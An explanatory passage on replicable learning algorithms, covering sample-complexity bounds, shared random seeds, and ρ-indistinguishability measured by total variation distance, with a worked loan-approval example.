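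For linear classifiers in d dimensions with margin τ and error rate ε, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{d^{10/9}}{\tau^{76/9}\,\rho^{20/9}\,\varepsilon^{28/9}}$$

examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ρ multiplies this by 4.7, and halving the margin multiplies it by about 350. A better algorithm may need fewer. Their other algorithms estimate averages and medians and find frequent items, but none of them trains a deep network.

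*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out that the shared string corresponds to the seed of a training run. But fixing the seed of an ordinary network is unlikely to help, because training can magnify even tiny differences between runs. A replicable algorithm has to use its random numbers to absorb the differences between samples. In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) prove that for many tasks, no algorithm can bring the probability of identical results arbitrarily close to 1 unless its runs share their random numbers.

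### One answer or a distribution of answers

Kalavasis and colleagues drop the shared string and compare the distributions of classifiers that a procedure can return. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A procedure A is ρ-indistinguishable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_1,S_2}\,[\,d_{TV}(A(S_1),\, A(S_2))\,] \le \rho$$

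"Indistinguishable" is meant statistically here. If ρ is small, someone who sees one trained classifier can do little better than guess at random which of the two samples produced it.

Suppose a procedure can return only two classifiers, one that approves an applicant and one that rejects her. It returns the approving one with probability 50% on one sample and 52% on another, so the distance is 0.02. If the two runs use separate random numbers, they disagree about her half the time. But the runs can instead share one random number between 0 and 1, with the first approving her if it is below 0.50 and the second if it is below 0.52. They then disagree only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time.

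Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this works in general. Every ρ-replicable algorithm is ρ-indistinguishable. Conversely, if the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as digital images can, every ρ-indistinguishable procedure has a version that returns classifiers with the same probabilities and is replicable with parameter

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.02, this is 3.9%. The construction requires knowing how probable each classifier is for a given sample, so it is impractical for a neural network.

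In the example, the approval rate of about 50% hardly depends on the sample, so it reflects the population and the training procedure. Whether the applicant is approved depends on the random number, even if two lenders use the same one.
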